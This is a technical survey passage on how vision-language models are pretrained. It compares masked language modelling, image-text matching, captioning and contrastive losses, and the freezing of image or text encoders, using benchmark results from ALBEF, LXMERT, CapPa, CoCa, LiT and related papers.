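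The measured gain from hard negatives was small. They raised ALBEF's accuracy on VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 73.3% to 73.8%, whereas adding the contrastive loss had raised it from 71.4% to 73.3%. For search, ALBEF makes a shortlist with the contrastive scores and re-ranks it with the ITM scores. With a shortlist of 128, re-ranking raised average recall in image search from 91.0% to 94.0%, and a model trained without hard negatives still reached 93.7%. *GRIT-VLP* (2022) argues that the quality of the negatives determines how well ITM works, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

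### Predicting a masked word

MLM typically hides 15% of a caption's words, and its loss is

−log p(masked words | other words, image)

Tan and Bansal give the example of a caption with the word "carrot" hidden. The rest of the sentence isn't enough to identify the word, but the picture shows what it is.

Li and colleagues interpret MLM as maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between a hidden word and everything else the network receives. That quantity splits into two parts:

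I(word; other words, image) = I(word; other words) + I(word; image | other words)

In masked language modelling, using the image can lower the loss only when the rest of the sentence doesn't already determine the masked word.

For many masked words, the image adds almost nothing to the prediction. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language*, ran the published LXMERT model on about 214,000 sentences with and without their images. They found that 45 to 50% of the words that standard masking hides are stop-words, such as "a" and "the", or punctuation. For these, the right answer was among the model's top five guesses 96% of the time without the image and 98% with it. For the remaining content words, the image raised this figure from 56% to 76%. When the last word of "A person performs a stunt jump on a motorcycle" was hidden,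 for example, the model gave it a probability of about 2% without the image and 78% with it. Captions are also so short that random masking hid nothing in 36% of LXMERT's sentences.

Starting from a network already good at language can make the problem worse. Tan and Bansal found that initialising LXMERT with the weights of BERT, a text-only model trained with MLM, harmed its training. They reasoned that BERT predicts words fairly well without using the image. In the experiments by Hendricks and colleagues, the same starting point lowered the retrieval score from 41.9% to 39.7%.

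Bitton and colleagues masked exactly one word per caption, choosing a word that names an object. With a tenth of the training data, this raised accuracy over standard masking by 0.7 to 0.9 points on two question-answering benchmarks and by 4 points on NLVR2, which tests whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. With all the data, the gain was minor on the question-answering benchmarks and 1.1 points on NLVR2. Masking one random word per caption also beat standard masking, so part of the improvement came from having a masked word in every caption. The models also became more responsive to pictures. Given the prompt "A photo of a" and a blank, the published LXMERT named an object in the picture with 10% of its top five guesses. A model trained to restore mostly content words reached 18%, with half the data and about a third of the training passes.

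*Uniform Masking Prevails in Vision-Language Pretraining* (2022) offers a simpler remedy, which is to keep choosing words at random but hide at least 60% of the sentence. The model then has fewer words to guess from, so it has to rely more on the image. In the paper's experiments, this was competitive with special masking strategies.

### What happens when one modality is missing?

Many early joint models also used masked region modelling, a visual counterpart to MLM. It hides a region of the image and trains the network to predict either the object detector's feature vector for that region or the detector's object label. In principle the design is symmetrical, since the image helps to predict words and the caption helps to predict regions.

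Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested whether images and text each help a model predict the other. They compared LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, which have different architectures but all started from BERT and trained on the same web captions with MLM, ITM and masked region classification.

The test data came from Flickr30k Entities, in which people have linked phrases in captions to the matching regions of photographs. The validation set has 1,000 images with five captions each, and yields 14,433 links. For each link, the team ran two tests:

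- They hid the phrase and measured how well the model predicted its words with the full image, without the matching object, and without any image. To remove visual input, they replaced region vectors with the dataset's average vector.
- They hid the region and measured how well the model predicted the detector's object label with the full caption, without the matching phrase, and without any text.

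Removing the whole image worsened word prediction by up to 25%. Removing all the text worsened region prediction by only 1 to 10%, and removing just the matching phrase worsened it by 0.5 to 3%. These percentages measure changes in different losses, so the ratio between them has no exact meaning. But removing text clearly had the smaller effect, which is odd because the caption often named the hidden object.

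The models had learned to use images to predict words. When given the image, they did this better than a BERT that had trained further on the same captions without pictures, but they did worse than that BERT without it.

Frank and colleagues then went through possible reasons for the neglect of text.

All five architectures showed the asymmetry, with LXMERT relying on text least and ViLBERT most. The team suspects that LXMERT's five image-only layers are enough to solve the region task without the caption.

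The standard loss compares the model's output with the detector's whole distribution over 1,601 object classes. When the team retrained UNITER to predict only the most probable class, removing all the text worsened prediction by 4%, consistent with the earlier result.

**Initialisation and pretraining order.** Starting from BERT's weights does not seem to explain the models' reliance on text. Training ViLBERT and UNITER from random weights changed their overall performance but not this reliance, and the same was true of training UNITER on the region task before introducing captions.

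**Region overlap.** Detected regions often overlap, so a visible neighbour may reveal a hidden object. The team retrained UNITER with neighbours hidden at several overlap thresholds, and with no neighbours hidden. This made no difference either, although earlier researchers had claimed that hiding overlapping regions forces a model to rely on language.

The region labels come from the detector, not from people, and they are noisy. In the 10,159 links where the caption's noun was also one of the detector's class names, the detector's top label matched that noun only 38% of the time, and its top ten labels included it 75% of the time. Most of the wrong labels were in the same broad category as the caption's noun, such as people.

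The team's remaining explanation was that the detector's labels were noisy. If those labels disagree with the caption most of the time, using the caption rarely helps a model predict them, so training won't encourage it. The models still ignored text when the team scored them against the human labels, or only on cases where the detector was right, which is consistent with their having learned to ignore it during training. But nobody retrained a model on clean labels, so the explanation rests on ruling out the alternatives.

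### Is text the anchor, or was the visual target poor?

For two reasons, these results do not prove that text is the centre of such models, even though the models use images to interpret text and hardly do the reverse.

Nothing held text fixed in these models. If anything served as a fixed reference point, it was the image features, which came from a frozen detector. The detector's classes were words that people had chosen when they labelled its training images, so language had shaped the image features before the models were trained on any captions. That influence came through the detector, not the models' training objectives.

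The second is that a bad target would produce the same asymmetry. A caption can't help to predict a detector's mistakes.

Researchers have tried visual targets that don't depend on a detector's labels. Dou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers*, hid 15% of an image's patches. In one version the model had to pick out the original patches from all those in the batch, and in another it had to predict a code that a separate network had assigned to each patch. Both versions made the finished model worse:

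| Training objectives | Accuracy on VQA | Right image ranked first (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|
| ITM | 72.6% | 53.7% |
| MLM | 74.2% | not reported |
| MLM and ITM | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| MLM, ITM and picking out patches | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| MLM, ITM and predicting patch codes | 74.2% | 59.8% |

So noisy detector labels can't be the whole problem. Dou and colleagues suggest that the objectives conflict, or that patches are too noisy to be worth predicting. Du and colleagues point out that a model can fill in a randomly hidden patch by copying its neighbours, much as it can fill in "the" from the rest of a sentence.

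Information imbalance probably contributes too. A photograph usually shows whether a missing word is "dog", but the word "dog" reveals almost nothing about a missing patch, and better labels would not change that. Dou and colleagues did not measure how much captions helped with the patches, so this explanation is an inference. Frank and colleagues recommend tasks designed so that the text matters, such as detecting only the objects that a sentence mentions.

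### Why ALBEF and BLIP kept only the text losses

By 2021 there was little evidence that the visual loss was worth including. When Hendricks and colleagues dropped it and retuned the learning rate, their retrieval score fell only from 41.9% to 41.1% on Flickr30k and rose slightly on a second dataset. Dropping masked language modelling instead cut the Flickr30k score to 20.2%.

ALBEF also removed the object detector, which needs expensive annotations for training and high-resolution images at inference. Without a detector, the model had no region labels to predict. Li and colleagues kept the contrastive loss, ITM and MLM. Their model beat earlier detector-based models on question answering and ran more than ten times faster than one of them.

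*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), the successor from the same company, also has no visual prediction loss. It keeps the contrastive loss and ITM but replaces MLM with captioning, because captioning also teaches a model to generate coherent text.

BLIP also uses ITM to clean up the web text that later models train on, which includes captions such as "from bridge near my house". The BLIP team fine-tuned one copy of the model to write new captions and another to judge whether a caption matches its image. They then discarded every caption, old or new, that the ITM classifier rejected. Training a new model on the cleaned data raised the share of COCO photographs for which it ranked a correct caption first from 78.4% to 80.6%.

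### What survives

The detector-based networks of 2019 and 2020 are now history, but their text losses live on in altered forms.

Feng, Wei and Owens (2025) designed masked diffusion captioning, the clearest descendant of MLM, to train image encoders (*Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*). An encoder processes the image alone, and a separate text decoder uses the image features to restore the caption. Each training step draws a masking rate t between 50% and 100%, hides each word with probability t, and multiplies the loss on the hidden words by 1/t. To write a caption, the decoder starts with every word hidden and repeatedly fills in the word it predicts with the highest confidence.

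The high masking rates address the weakness that Bitton and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues report that at a fixed rate of 15%, the model often predicts masked words from the words around them and learns weaker visual features. Masking every word also has a drawback, because the decoder then has to learn the structure of language and the content of images at once. On a small dataset with many short captions, drawing masking rates from 50 to 100% gave an ImageNet accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 29.3% for rates from 0 to 100%.

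The team trained probes on the encoders' features to compare masked diffusion with CLIP and with ordinary captioning, which predicts words from left to right. For a mid-sized encoder trained on web captions, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 78.5% for CLIP, 77.4% for ordinary captioning and 77.2% for masked diffusion. On 10 million images with detailed machine-written captions, the figures were 74.8%, 80.6% and 80.2%. The two datasets contain different images, so comparing results across them doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. Within the second dataset, though, all three methods trained on the same pairs, and both captioning methods made much better use of them than CLIP did.

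Masked diffusion was also far better than CLIP at telling correct captions from altered ones, scoring 84.6% against CLIP's 53.6% on a test of relations between objects. Some of this advantage may come from language alone, since a caption with scrambled words is improbable whatever the picture shows. Ordinary captioning scored only slightly lower than masked diffusion on most of these tests. Masked diffusion has so far been tried only at academic scale, and it requires the caption's length in advance.

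ITM is now used mainly as one of several training losses. *BLIP-2* (2023) kept it alongside contrastive and text-generation losses and, like ALBEF, uses it to re-rank candidates, 128 in this case. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley, 2025) adds a few layers of attention between the upper parts of an image encoder and a text encoder. It trains them with a contrastive loss, ITM with moderately hard negatives, and a loss that encourages consistent attention in both directions. Adding ITM to the contrastive loss improved retrieval by 1.0 to 1.4 points and question answering by 0.9. Retrieval doesn't use the joint layers, so ITM must have improved the separate encoders. *HNC* (2026) fine-tunes the ITM version of BLIP on captions deliberately written to be wrong in some detail, so its hard negatives aren't limited to the captions in a batch.

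Visual masking has also returned, but the model no longer uses captions to predict what is hidden. *TIPSv2* (2026) trains an image encoder with CLIP's loss and two losses that use only images. In one of them, a student network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to match the features that a teacher network computes from the whole image. These features replace detector labels and raw patches as the prediction target.

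## How does captioning pull visual features toward language?

A captioning model consists of an image encoder and a text decoder, which predicts the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The image encoder learns only from the decoder's prediction errors, and the model never compares an image embedding with a text embedding.

### From a wrong word back to the image

For an image x and a caption with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the captioning loss is

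−Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

During training, the decoder receives the true earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have predicted different ones, so it can process the whole caption in one pass.

At position t the decoder computes a vector sₜ. It scores each token w in its vocabulary by the product sₜ · e(w), where e(w) is a learned vector for that token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows the direction in which a training step pushes sₜ:

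e(yₜ) − Σ_w P(w) e(w)

The first term is the vector of the correct token. The second is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the probability the decoder assigned to each token.

The image encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, and the decoder's cross-attention layers give each text position a weighted sum of these vectors. Backpropagation sends the correction for each predicted word back through the same attention weights, so the patches that contributed most to the prediction tend to receive most of the correction. The corrections from all the words then add up in the updates to the encoder's parameters.

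The image-to-text half of CLIP's loss produces a push of the same form, moving an image embedding toward the correct caption's vector and away from a probability-weighted average of the caption vectors in the batch. But CLIP contrasts the correct caption only with the others in the batch, while a captioner contrasts the correct token with every other token in its vocabulary, which had about 32,000 tokens in the experiments by Tschannen and colleagues. A captioner also has no caption vector to pull its image features toward, and its token vectors are at the decoder's output, several layers away from those features.

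### Why early words teach the encoder more

If the decoder gives the correct word a probability of 98%, the two terms above nearly cancel and the loss on that word is only 0.02, compared with 3.9 at a probability of 2%. A word that the decoder can predict from the earlier words therefore barely trains the image encoder.

The image can lower the average loss on token t by at most I(yₜ; X | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the information it adds to the earlier words. At the start of a caption there are few earlier words, so the decoder has to rely on the image. In "a plate of food with a fried egg", it needs the image to predict "plate" but hardly needs it for "egg". Tschannen and colleagues argue that early tokens probably provide a stronger training signal for this reason. But a late word can be just as hard to guess. In one of their test captions, "Street signs on the corner of Gladys and Detroit", the model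 has to read the sign to predict the last word.

They call the ordinary method Cap and their modified version CapPa, for captioning with parallel prediction. In CapPa, 75% of the training examples hide the whole caption from the decoder, which receives a row of identical mask tokens instead. The loss on these examples is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x)

and the decoder has to predict every word from the image and the word's position alone. The other 25% of examples use ordinary captioning. The change doesn't make training more expensive.

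After 900 million training examples, the team tested the encoders by fitting a simple classifier to ten labelled images per class. CapPa scored 50.4% on ImageNet, against 49.7% for Cap. The gain was larger on pet breeds (76.2% against 72.6%) and car models (78.5% against 74.7%).

Other variants complicate the explanation a little. Using parallel prediction for only 25% of examples scored 46.7% on ImageNet, worse than not using it at all. Reversing half the captions, which puts late words first, didn't help either. If a word's position were the main problem, reversal should have helped by spreading the training signal more evenly. But reversal still lets the decoder guess words from their neighbours, which parallel prediction prevents. Hiding only some of the words brought no improvement in these experiments, although Feng and colleagues later made partial masking work in masked diffusion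 captioning.

### One dog in the batch

The four photographs of dogs and cats with red or blue collars show how captioning differs from contrastive training. Suppose each caption names the animal and the collar colour, as in "a dog with a red collar", and all four combinations are equally common. A decoder without the image has a loss of log 2 on the animal and log 2 on the colour. An encoder that stores only the animal removes the animal loss, and one that also stores the collar colour removes both. Contrastive training also rewards storing both when all four photographs are in the batch.

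In a batch of two photographs, one of a dog with a red collar and one of a cat with a blue collar, the animal alone is enough to match each photograph with its caption, so contrastive training does not push the encoder to represent the collar. A captioner still has to predict "red" or "blue", and its loss on that word stays at log 2 until the encoder supplies the colour.

Real batches hold thousands of captions, including many about dogs, which narrows the difference. A larger batch is more likely to contain another caption that differs from the right one in only one detail. When Tschannen and colleagues doubled the batch size of their contrastive models from about 8,000 to 16,000, results improved on all ten tasks in their main test. Their captioning models gained nothing from batches larger than 8,000.

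A drawback of captioning is that the model has to predict every word, even fragments such as "2 jpg" that CLIP's text encoder can ignore. Radford and colleagues chose contrastive training partly because they believed predicting the exact words was unnecessarily hard.

### The comparison that revived captioning

To test that belief, Tschannen and colleagues trained captioning models and new CLIP-style models on the same billion web images with their alt-text, using up to nine billion training examples per model. The smaller captioning model had 192 million parameters and the smaller CLIP-style model had 197 million, and both needed about the same computing time per example.

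The team then froze the image encoders and trained a new decoder on top of each to classify images, write captions and answer questions. B/16 and L/14 are two encoder sizes, with about 86 million and 303 million parameters. OCR-VQA questions require reading text in images, while VQAv2, the second version of the VQA benchmark, and GQA contain questions about photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | CapPa, B/16 | Retrained CLIP, B/16 | CapPa, L/14 | Retrained CLIP, L/14 |
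|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| OCR-VQA | 62.2 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 61.3 |
| VQAv2 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
| GQA | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

Captioning matched contrastive training on ImageNet and was clearly better at reading text in images. One would expect this advantage, because captioning trains a model to predict every word of the alt-text, which sometimes repeats words that appear in the image. But part of the lead depends on the data. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on a different dataset, scored 60.0% on OCR-VQA at the smaller size and beat CapPa on GQA.

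Results from the larger encoders also fit the argument about batches. CapPa did better than the contrastive encoder on five of six datasets with closely related classes, such as dog breeds, flowers and car models, usually by one or two percentage points. It did worse on five of six datasets with broad classes, by less than one point.

The gap between captioning and contrastive encoders narrows when the classifier can learn which patches to attend to. With a linear classifier on the averaged patch features, the smaller CapPa encoder scored 78.3% on ImageNet and the contrastive one 80.2%. With a classifier that learned which patches to attend to, the scores were 82.0% and 82.6%. Contrastive training has to summarise an image in one vector, whereas a captioning decoder can attend to any patch.

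The type of encoder helps explain why captioning looked so poor in 2021. Radford and colleagues compared the methods using a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning trailed contrastive training in zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 15.1 points with a ResNet-50, but by only 8.4 points with a B/16 vision transformer.

### Word order, or good English?

Contrastive models are often bad at telling a caption from a scrambled version of it. A batch of real captions almost never contains a scrambled one like "the park is playing in the boy", so training gives little reward for noticing word order. A captioner should do better because it has to predict words in order.

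Tschannen and colleagues tested this with ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark in which a model must pick the true caption over altered ones. Their captioner, Cap, scored each caption by its log-probability. On the test that scrambles captions from the COCO dataset, Cap picked the right one 99.0% of the time and the retrained CLIP 37.0%. A captioner they trained without images scored 98.7%.

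A short calculation explains how a model can do so well without the picture. Contrastive training estimates the ratio r = p(y|x) / p(y), while a captioner estimates p(y|x) itself. Rearranging gives

log p(y|x) = log r + log p(y)

The last term is how probable the caption is as text, regardless of the image. Scrambled sentences have a very low p(y), so a captioner rejects them without using the image. The image raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on ARO's relation test, from 86.2% to 86.6%, but by 5.2 points on the attribute test, from 83.7% to 88.9%.

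*SugarCrepe* (2023) introduced a benchmark to remove this shortcut. ChatGPT wrote fluent but incorrect captions, and a filtering step then balanced the correct and incorrect captions so that existing models of grammar and common sense could no longer tell them apart. Tschannen and colleagues wrote that a model that can't see the images does no better than chance on the benchmark, and they took their captioners' high scores as strong evidence that captioning teaches something contrastive training doesn't.

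That evidence is weaker than it looked. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained blind captioners, which see no images, on web captions and tested them on SugarCrepe. The captioners averaged about 79%, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 73% with the images. SugarCrepe's filter had removed only the text cues that one particular set of models could detect. The grammar model used for filtering scored 53%, but a different language model scored 80%.

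Comparing the two papers shows where language is enough. The comparison is rough because a different team trained the blind captioner on different data.

| SugarCrepe accuracy (%) | Cap, with image | Captioner without image | Retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added object | 98.6 | 97.5 | 86.4 |
| Added attribute | 99.3 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Swapped objects | 79.3 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Swapped attributes | 88.7 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
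| Replaced relation | 85.2 | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| Replaced attribute | 88.3 | 70.8 | 84.6 |
| Replaced object | 91.1 | 58.2 | 94.1 |

Language accounts for nearly all of the captioner's success when the wrong caption adds a detail, and for most of it when the wrong caption swaps two objects. The image adds about 11 or 12 points for swapped attributes and replaced relations, so captioners probably learn something about which attribute belongs to which object. Language helps least when one object replaces another, and there the contrastive model outperforms the captioner.

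Some of the captioner's mistakes also come from the language term. In the tests with added details, Tschannen and colleagues traced CapPa's only errors to spelling mistakes in the true captions. One caption said that a stuffed animal was sitting on a "toliet", and CapPa preferred a false caption about a "decorated toilet". It chose correctly once the team fixed the spelling. Subtracting a blind captioner's score would remove log p(y) and leave log r, making the comparison with CLIP fairer.

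### Captioning without a contrastive loss since 2025

*OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the text encoder, and therefore the contrastive loss, from an encoder recipe that had combined contrastive and captioning losses. This left an image encoder and a text decoder, which the team trained on machine-written captions. They also randomly discarded about two thirds of the image vectors before they reached the decoder, which reduced the compute needed for training.

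With an L/14 encoder, training time fell from 83 to 57 hours and memory per chip from 24.5 to 13.8 gigabytes. When the team attached the encoder to a language model, accuracy barely changed on most benchmarks. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, it rose from 68.3% to 68.9%. Accuracy on questions about charts fell from 68.0% to 62.3%, though there was no such drop with a larger encoder. The comparison shows that a contrastive loss isn't necessary for a good encoder, but it doesn't measure what the loss contributes, because the new version also used improved captions.

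*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan et al., 2026) also removes the separate decoder. Its model, GenLIP, is a single transformer that receives the image patches followed by the caption. Patches can attend to all other patches, each word can attend to the patches and to earlier words, and the loss covers only the words. The same weights therefore process the image and predict the text. Leaving out the text lets the model serve as an image encoder.

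In their first version, the network gathered the content of the whole image into a few vectors. The words attended mostly to those, and the remaining patches became less informative. The team then added a learned gate that can reduce the output of each attention layer, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to between 83 and 84%, depending on the training stage. So even a pure captioning loss can produce a compressed summary of the image if the architecture makes that easy.

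Fang and colleagues also trained three methods on the same two billion examples with machine-written captions, then attached each encoder to a language model. The average scores over 14 benchmarks were 54.4 for SigLIP's contrastive method, 55.9 for OpenVision 2's method and 57.2 for GenLIP. On ImageNet, however, the published SigLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders reached 86.7% and 88.9%, above every version of GenLIP. Those encoders had trained on far more examples, so the loss alone may not explain the gap.

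### Does a weak decoder burden the encoder with grammar?

An image encoder that learns through a decoder could end up doing some of the decoder's work. Maniadis Metaxas, Bulat and colleagues (2026) argue in *UltraViT* that this happens when the decoder is very small. If the decoder can't model grammar and phrasing well, training will use some of the encoder's capacity to compensate. They were designing an encoder for phones, which has little capacity to spare.

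To fix this, they used a full language model as the decoder. They first trained it to accept images, then froze it and continued training the image encoder through it. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, the encoder scored 67.5% before this stage. It scored 70.0% after training with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters and 72.0% with one of 1.5 billion. Alternating between the two language models gave 71.8% with less compute.

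These results fit the argument, but the team didn't measure how much grammar the encoder had stored, and a larger language model may simply provide better corrections. Two other findings suggest that small decoders aren't always harmful. Tschannen and colleagues got their best ImageNet results with a six-layer decoder and slightly worse results with three or twelve layers. GenLIP, the extreme case, has its encoder do all of the language modelling and still beat OpenVision 2's method on the same data.

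Starting from a pretrained language model doesn't reliably help either. When Tschannen and colleagues used a frozen decoder from T5, a text-only language model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 48.7% to 42.8%. It recovered to 48.6% when they let the decoder's weights change. Fang and colleagues trained a GenLIP-like network from both a language model's weights and random weights, and the random start gave better average results (56.0 against 54.8). They suspect that the pretrained network relies on language instead of learning to use the image. Tan and Bansal noticed a similar problem with BERT in 2019. Freezing may have worked for the UltraViT team because their language model, unlike T5, had already received images as input.

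### What each loss adds in a hybrid

Some models use both losses. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, short for Contrastive Captioners, trained one model on the sum

L = λ_con · L_contrastive + λ_cap · L_captioning

with weights of 1 and 2. The two losses need different things from the text. The contrastive loss needs a caption embedding that doesn't depend on the image, while captioning needs words that do. CoCa therefore splits its decoder in half. The lower layers process only the text and produce its embedding, and the upper layers attend to the image and predict the words. On the image side, the contrastive loss uses a single summary vector and the captioning loss uses 256 vectors.

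The team trained a smaller version with each loss alone and with both:

| Training loss | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) | VQA (%) | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 70.7 | 59.2 | 1.00 |
| Captioning only | not reported | 68.9 | 1.17 |
| Both | 71.6 | 69.0 | 1.18 |

Nearly all the ability to answer questions comes from captioning, while the contrastive loss creates a space in which images and class names can be compared. Training with both losses also gives slightly better zero-shot classification than contrastive training alone. The gap in visual question answering (VQA) overstates how much the image features differ, because the contrastive-only model had no pretrained layers for combining image and text, so the team had to add some.

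The number of image vectors also matters. When CoCa's captioning decoder received one vector instead of 256, VQA accuracy fell from 69.0% to 64.4%. Some of the benefit credited to the captioning loss therefore depends on giving the decoder detailed image features.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) adds a text decoder and gives its losses the same weight as SigLIP's sigmoid loss. The decoder writes captions, half of them by predicting all the tokens at once. It also predicts the coordinates of a region from a phrase that describes it, and describes a region from its coordinates. An object detector produces the region labels automatically. For most of the models, the last fifth of training adds two losses that use only images. The decoder serves only to train the encoder, so the released models don't include it.

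The coordinates make a large difference on RefCOCO, where a model has to find the object that a phrase refers to. With frozen L-sized encoders, Cap scored 60.6%, CapPa 64.2%, CLIP 65.2% and SigLIP 67.3%. SigLIP 2 reached 86.0%, and LocCa, an earlier model with the same decoder tasks but no contrastive loss, scored 88.3%. An encoder evidently learns little about where things are from ordinary captioning, and much more when the text it must predict includes locations. In this case the content of the text mattered far more than the choice between captioning and contrastive training.

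### A weaker reference point, a stronger channel

A pure captioner has no text embeddings, so text is less clearly a fixed target for its image features. Its zero-shot classification is slow, because it must score every class name again for each new image, and not very accurate. At the B/16 size, CapPa scored 52.7% on ImageNet, compared with 64.1% for the retrained CLIP. When Tschannen and colleagues froze both image encoders and trained a new text encoder to match each, the two scored 70.2% and 70.0%. CapPa's image features were therefore already good enough, and in this set-up they were the fixed target for the text encoder.

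Captioning strengthens text as a channel because it trains the image features to be useful to a network that produces words. The best evidence comes from attaching finished encoders to a frozen T5 decoder and training only the cross-attention between them. CapPa's lead over the retrained CLIP on VQAv2 grew from 1.6 points with a newly trained decoder to 6.5 points with the frozen T5. The team tested a frozen GPT-2 only on captioning, where CapPa's lead was smaller than with T5 or a newly trained decoder, so the size of the advantage depends on the decoder and how it is connected. In GenLIP, some patches even correspond directly to words. When Fang and colleagues fed the vectors of single patches into the model's word-prediction layer, the most probable words often named what was in that part of the picture, though only in the two larger models.

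In captioning, as in contrastive training, text determines which visual details the encoder learns, but captioning uses more of each caption. It rewards the encoder for capturing every detail that the caption mentions and the decoder can't guess from other words, even if that detail isn't needed to distinguish the caption from others in the batch. Like CLIP's loss, it gives no reward for details that captions leave out.

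## Which encoder moves during alignment, the text one or the other?

Contrastive training normally adjusts both encoders, but developers can freeze either one, and its modality then becomes the fixed reference point. In the best-known comparison, freezing the image encoder worked better than freezing the text encoder.

### What freezing does to the loss

Freezing the image encoder keeps every image vector in the contrastive loss constant, so training can lower the loss only by moving the caption vectors. Each step pushes a caption toward its own image and away from the others in the batch, but the angles between the images never change. If the image encoder gives spaniels and setters similar vectors, the text encoder has to give their names similar vectors too. If the text encoder is frozen instead, the image encoder has to fit the existing angles between captions.

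Freezing the image encoder also prevents captions from filtering which visual details it stores. In the example of dogs and cats with red or blue collars, a frozen encoder will store collar colour only if it did so before alignment, whether or not the captions mention collars.

When the text encoder is frozen, the image encoder still learns from captions, so their content can affect which visual details it keeps. The fixed caption vectors also limit how clearly it can match an image to one of two similar captions. Suppose the captions for a red-collared dog and a blue-collared dog have a cosine similarity of 0.95. An image vector identical to the correct caption's vector then has a similarity of 1 with that caption and 0.95 with the other. That 0.05 difference strongly favors the correct caption at CLIP's final temperature, but only weakly at its starting temperature.

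CLIP and ALIGN train both encoders. LiT freezes the image encoder, while LanguageBind freezes the text encoder and aligns several other modalities to it. A fourth option is to freeze both encoders and train a small network on top of one of them, which makes the other encoder the reference point.

### LiT and the frozen image encoder

LiT stands for Locked-image Tuning. Zhai and colleagues compared three settings on their 4 billion image-text pairs, always with a text encoder that started from random weights:

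| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained image encoder, frozen | 70.1 | 61.7 | 70.9 | 88.1 |
| Pretrained image encoder, trainable | 57.2 | 50.2 | 62.1 | 74.8 |
| Image encoder from random weights | 50.6 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 70.3 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of freezing, because both image encoders start with the same weights. The third row also lacks the pretraining data.

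The poor results for frozen text encoders come from experiments on a smaller dataset of 15 million pairs, with 2,500 to 60,000 training steps and several learning rates. The team plots these results as curves without giving exact numbers. Pretraining the text encoder and leaving it trainable did help a little, adding 0.7 to 1.4 points on ImageNet for three text models when the image encoder was frozen.

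Zhai and colleagues compared losses on different data to find out why freezing the image encoder helped. The frozen version had a clearly worse loss on its training pairs but a better loss on COCO captions, which it had not seen. Simple classifiers fitted to a few labelled images also showed that contrastive training had made the image features less general. The researchers conclude that web captions are good for learning how words correspond to images but may be too noisy for learning the best image features. Captions that filter out useful visual detail would produce these results, but so could overfitting to one dataset. Their conclusion explains why freezing the image encoder helped, but not why a frozen text encoder did badly.

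The frozen encoder in the large experiments had learned from labelled images, so language may have shaped its features. The team therefore repeated the procedure with encoders pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Two of these reached 55.4% and 55.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the 55.9% of an encoder pretrained with labels on a broader dataset. Image features can therefore serve as the reference point even when they were learned without language.

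However, the reference has to be broad. An encoder pretrained only on photographs of places reached 28.5%. Another, pretrained on ImageNet's labels, scored 64.3% on ImageNet but was worse than the encoders pretrained without labels at matching COCO images with captions.

LiT's best model, with a larger image encoder, reached 85.2% on ImageNet. A shorter run reached 81.7% after 300 million pairs, whereas CLIP reached 76.2% after 12.8 billion. The advantage of freezing the image encoder was less clear in retrieval, where models with trainable image encoders sometimes overtook the frozen version after long training.

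### Better text encoders change the picture

Later projects got good results from frozen text encoders by using large language models. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained only an image encoder to match a language model's fixed caption vectors. The resulting model, LIFT, outperformed CLIP in most tests involving long captions or the way words combine. *FLAME* (2024) gives a frozen language model several prompts for each long caption to produce several text vectors, then trains an image encoder and a small network to match them.

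These results don't overturn LiT's ranking, because LIFT's main comparison is with a jointly trained CLIP, not with a frozen image encoder. But they suggest that freezing the text encoder worked poorly in LiT partly because of that encoder's quality.

Freezing the text encoder also lets a company that has stored millions of text embeddings keep using them without recomputing them. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes this advantage but finds that freezing a text-only language model seems to limit how well it handles other modalities. In its experiments, training the image encoder greatly improved the embeddings on multimodal tasks. Many of the strongest recent embedding models train both the image encoder and the language model.

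### ShareLock and the knowledge in text

*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a language model that has never received an image can contribute to image classification. The study freezes both the language model and DINOv2, and trains only a linear layer that maps the language model's vectors into DINOv2's space.

Their first experiment used animals, birds, aircraft and ImageNet categories. The training and test classes never overlapped, so the linear layer had to learn a mapping that applied to new classes and could not just memorise where each class belonged. When the team replaced the language vectors with arbitrary codes, accuracy on new classes was 4.5%, close to chance. With class names, it was 14.2% for BERT-Large and 42.8% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Giving Gemma-2 machine-written encyclopedia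 articles about the classes raised its accuracy to 45.0%.

Language models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were usually better at this task (r = 0.768). Larger models often do better on both, and their wider vectors also give the linear layer more parameters, so the correlation doesn't isolate language ability. In a closer comparison of models with the same training data and size, those trained to predict the next word beat those trained with masked language modelling by an average of 2.7 points.

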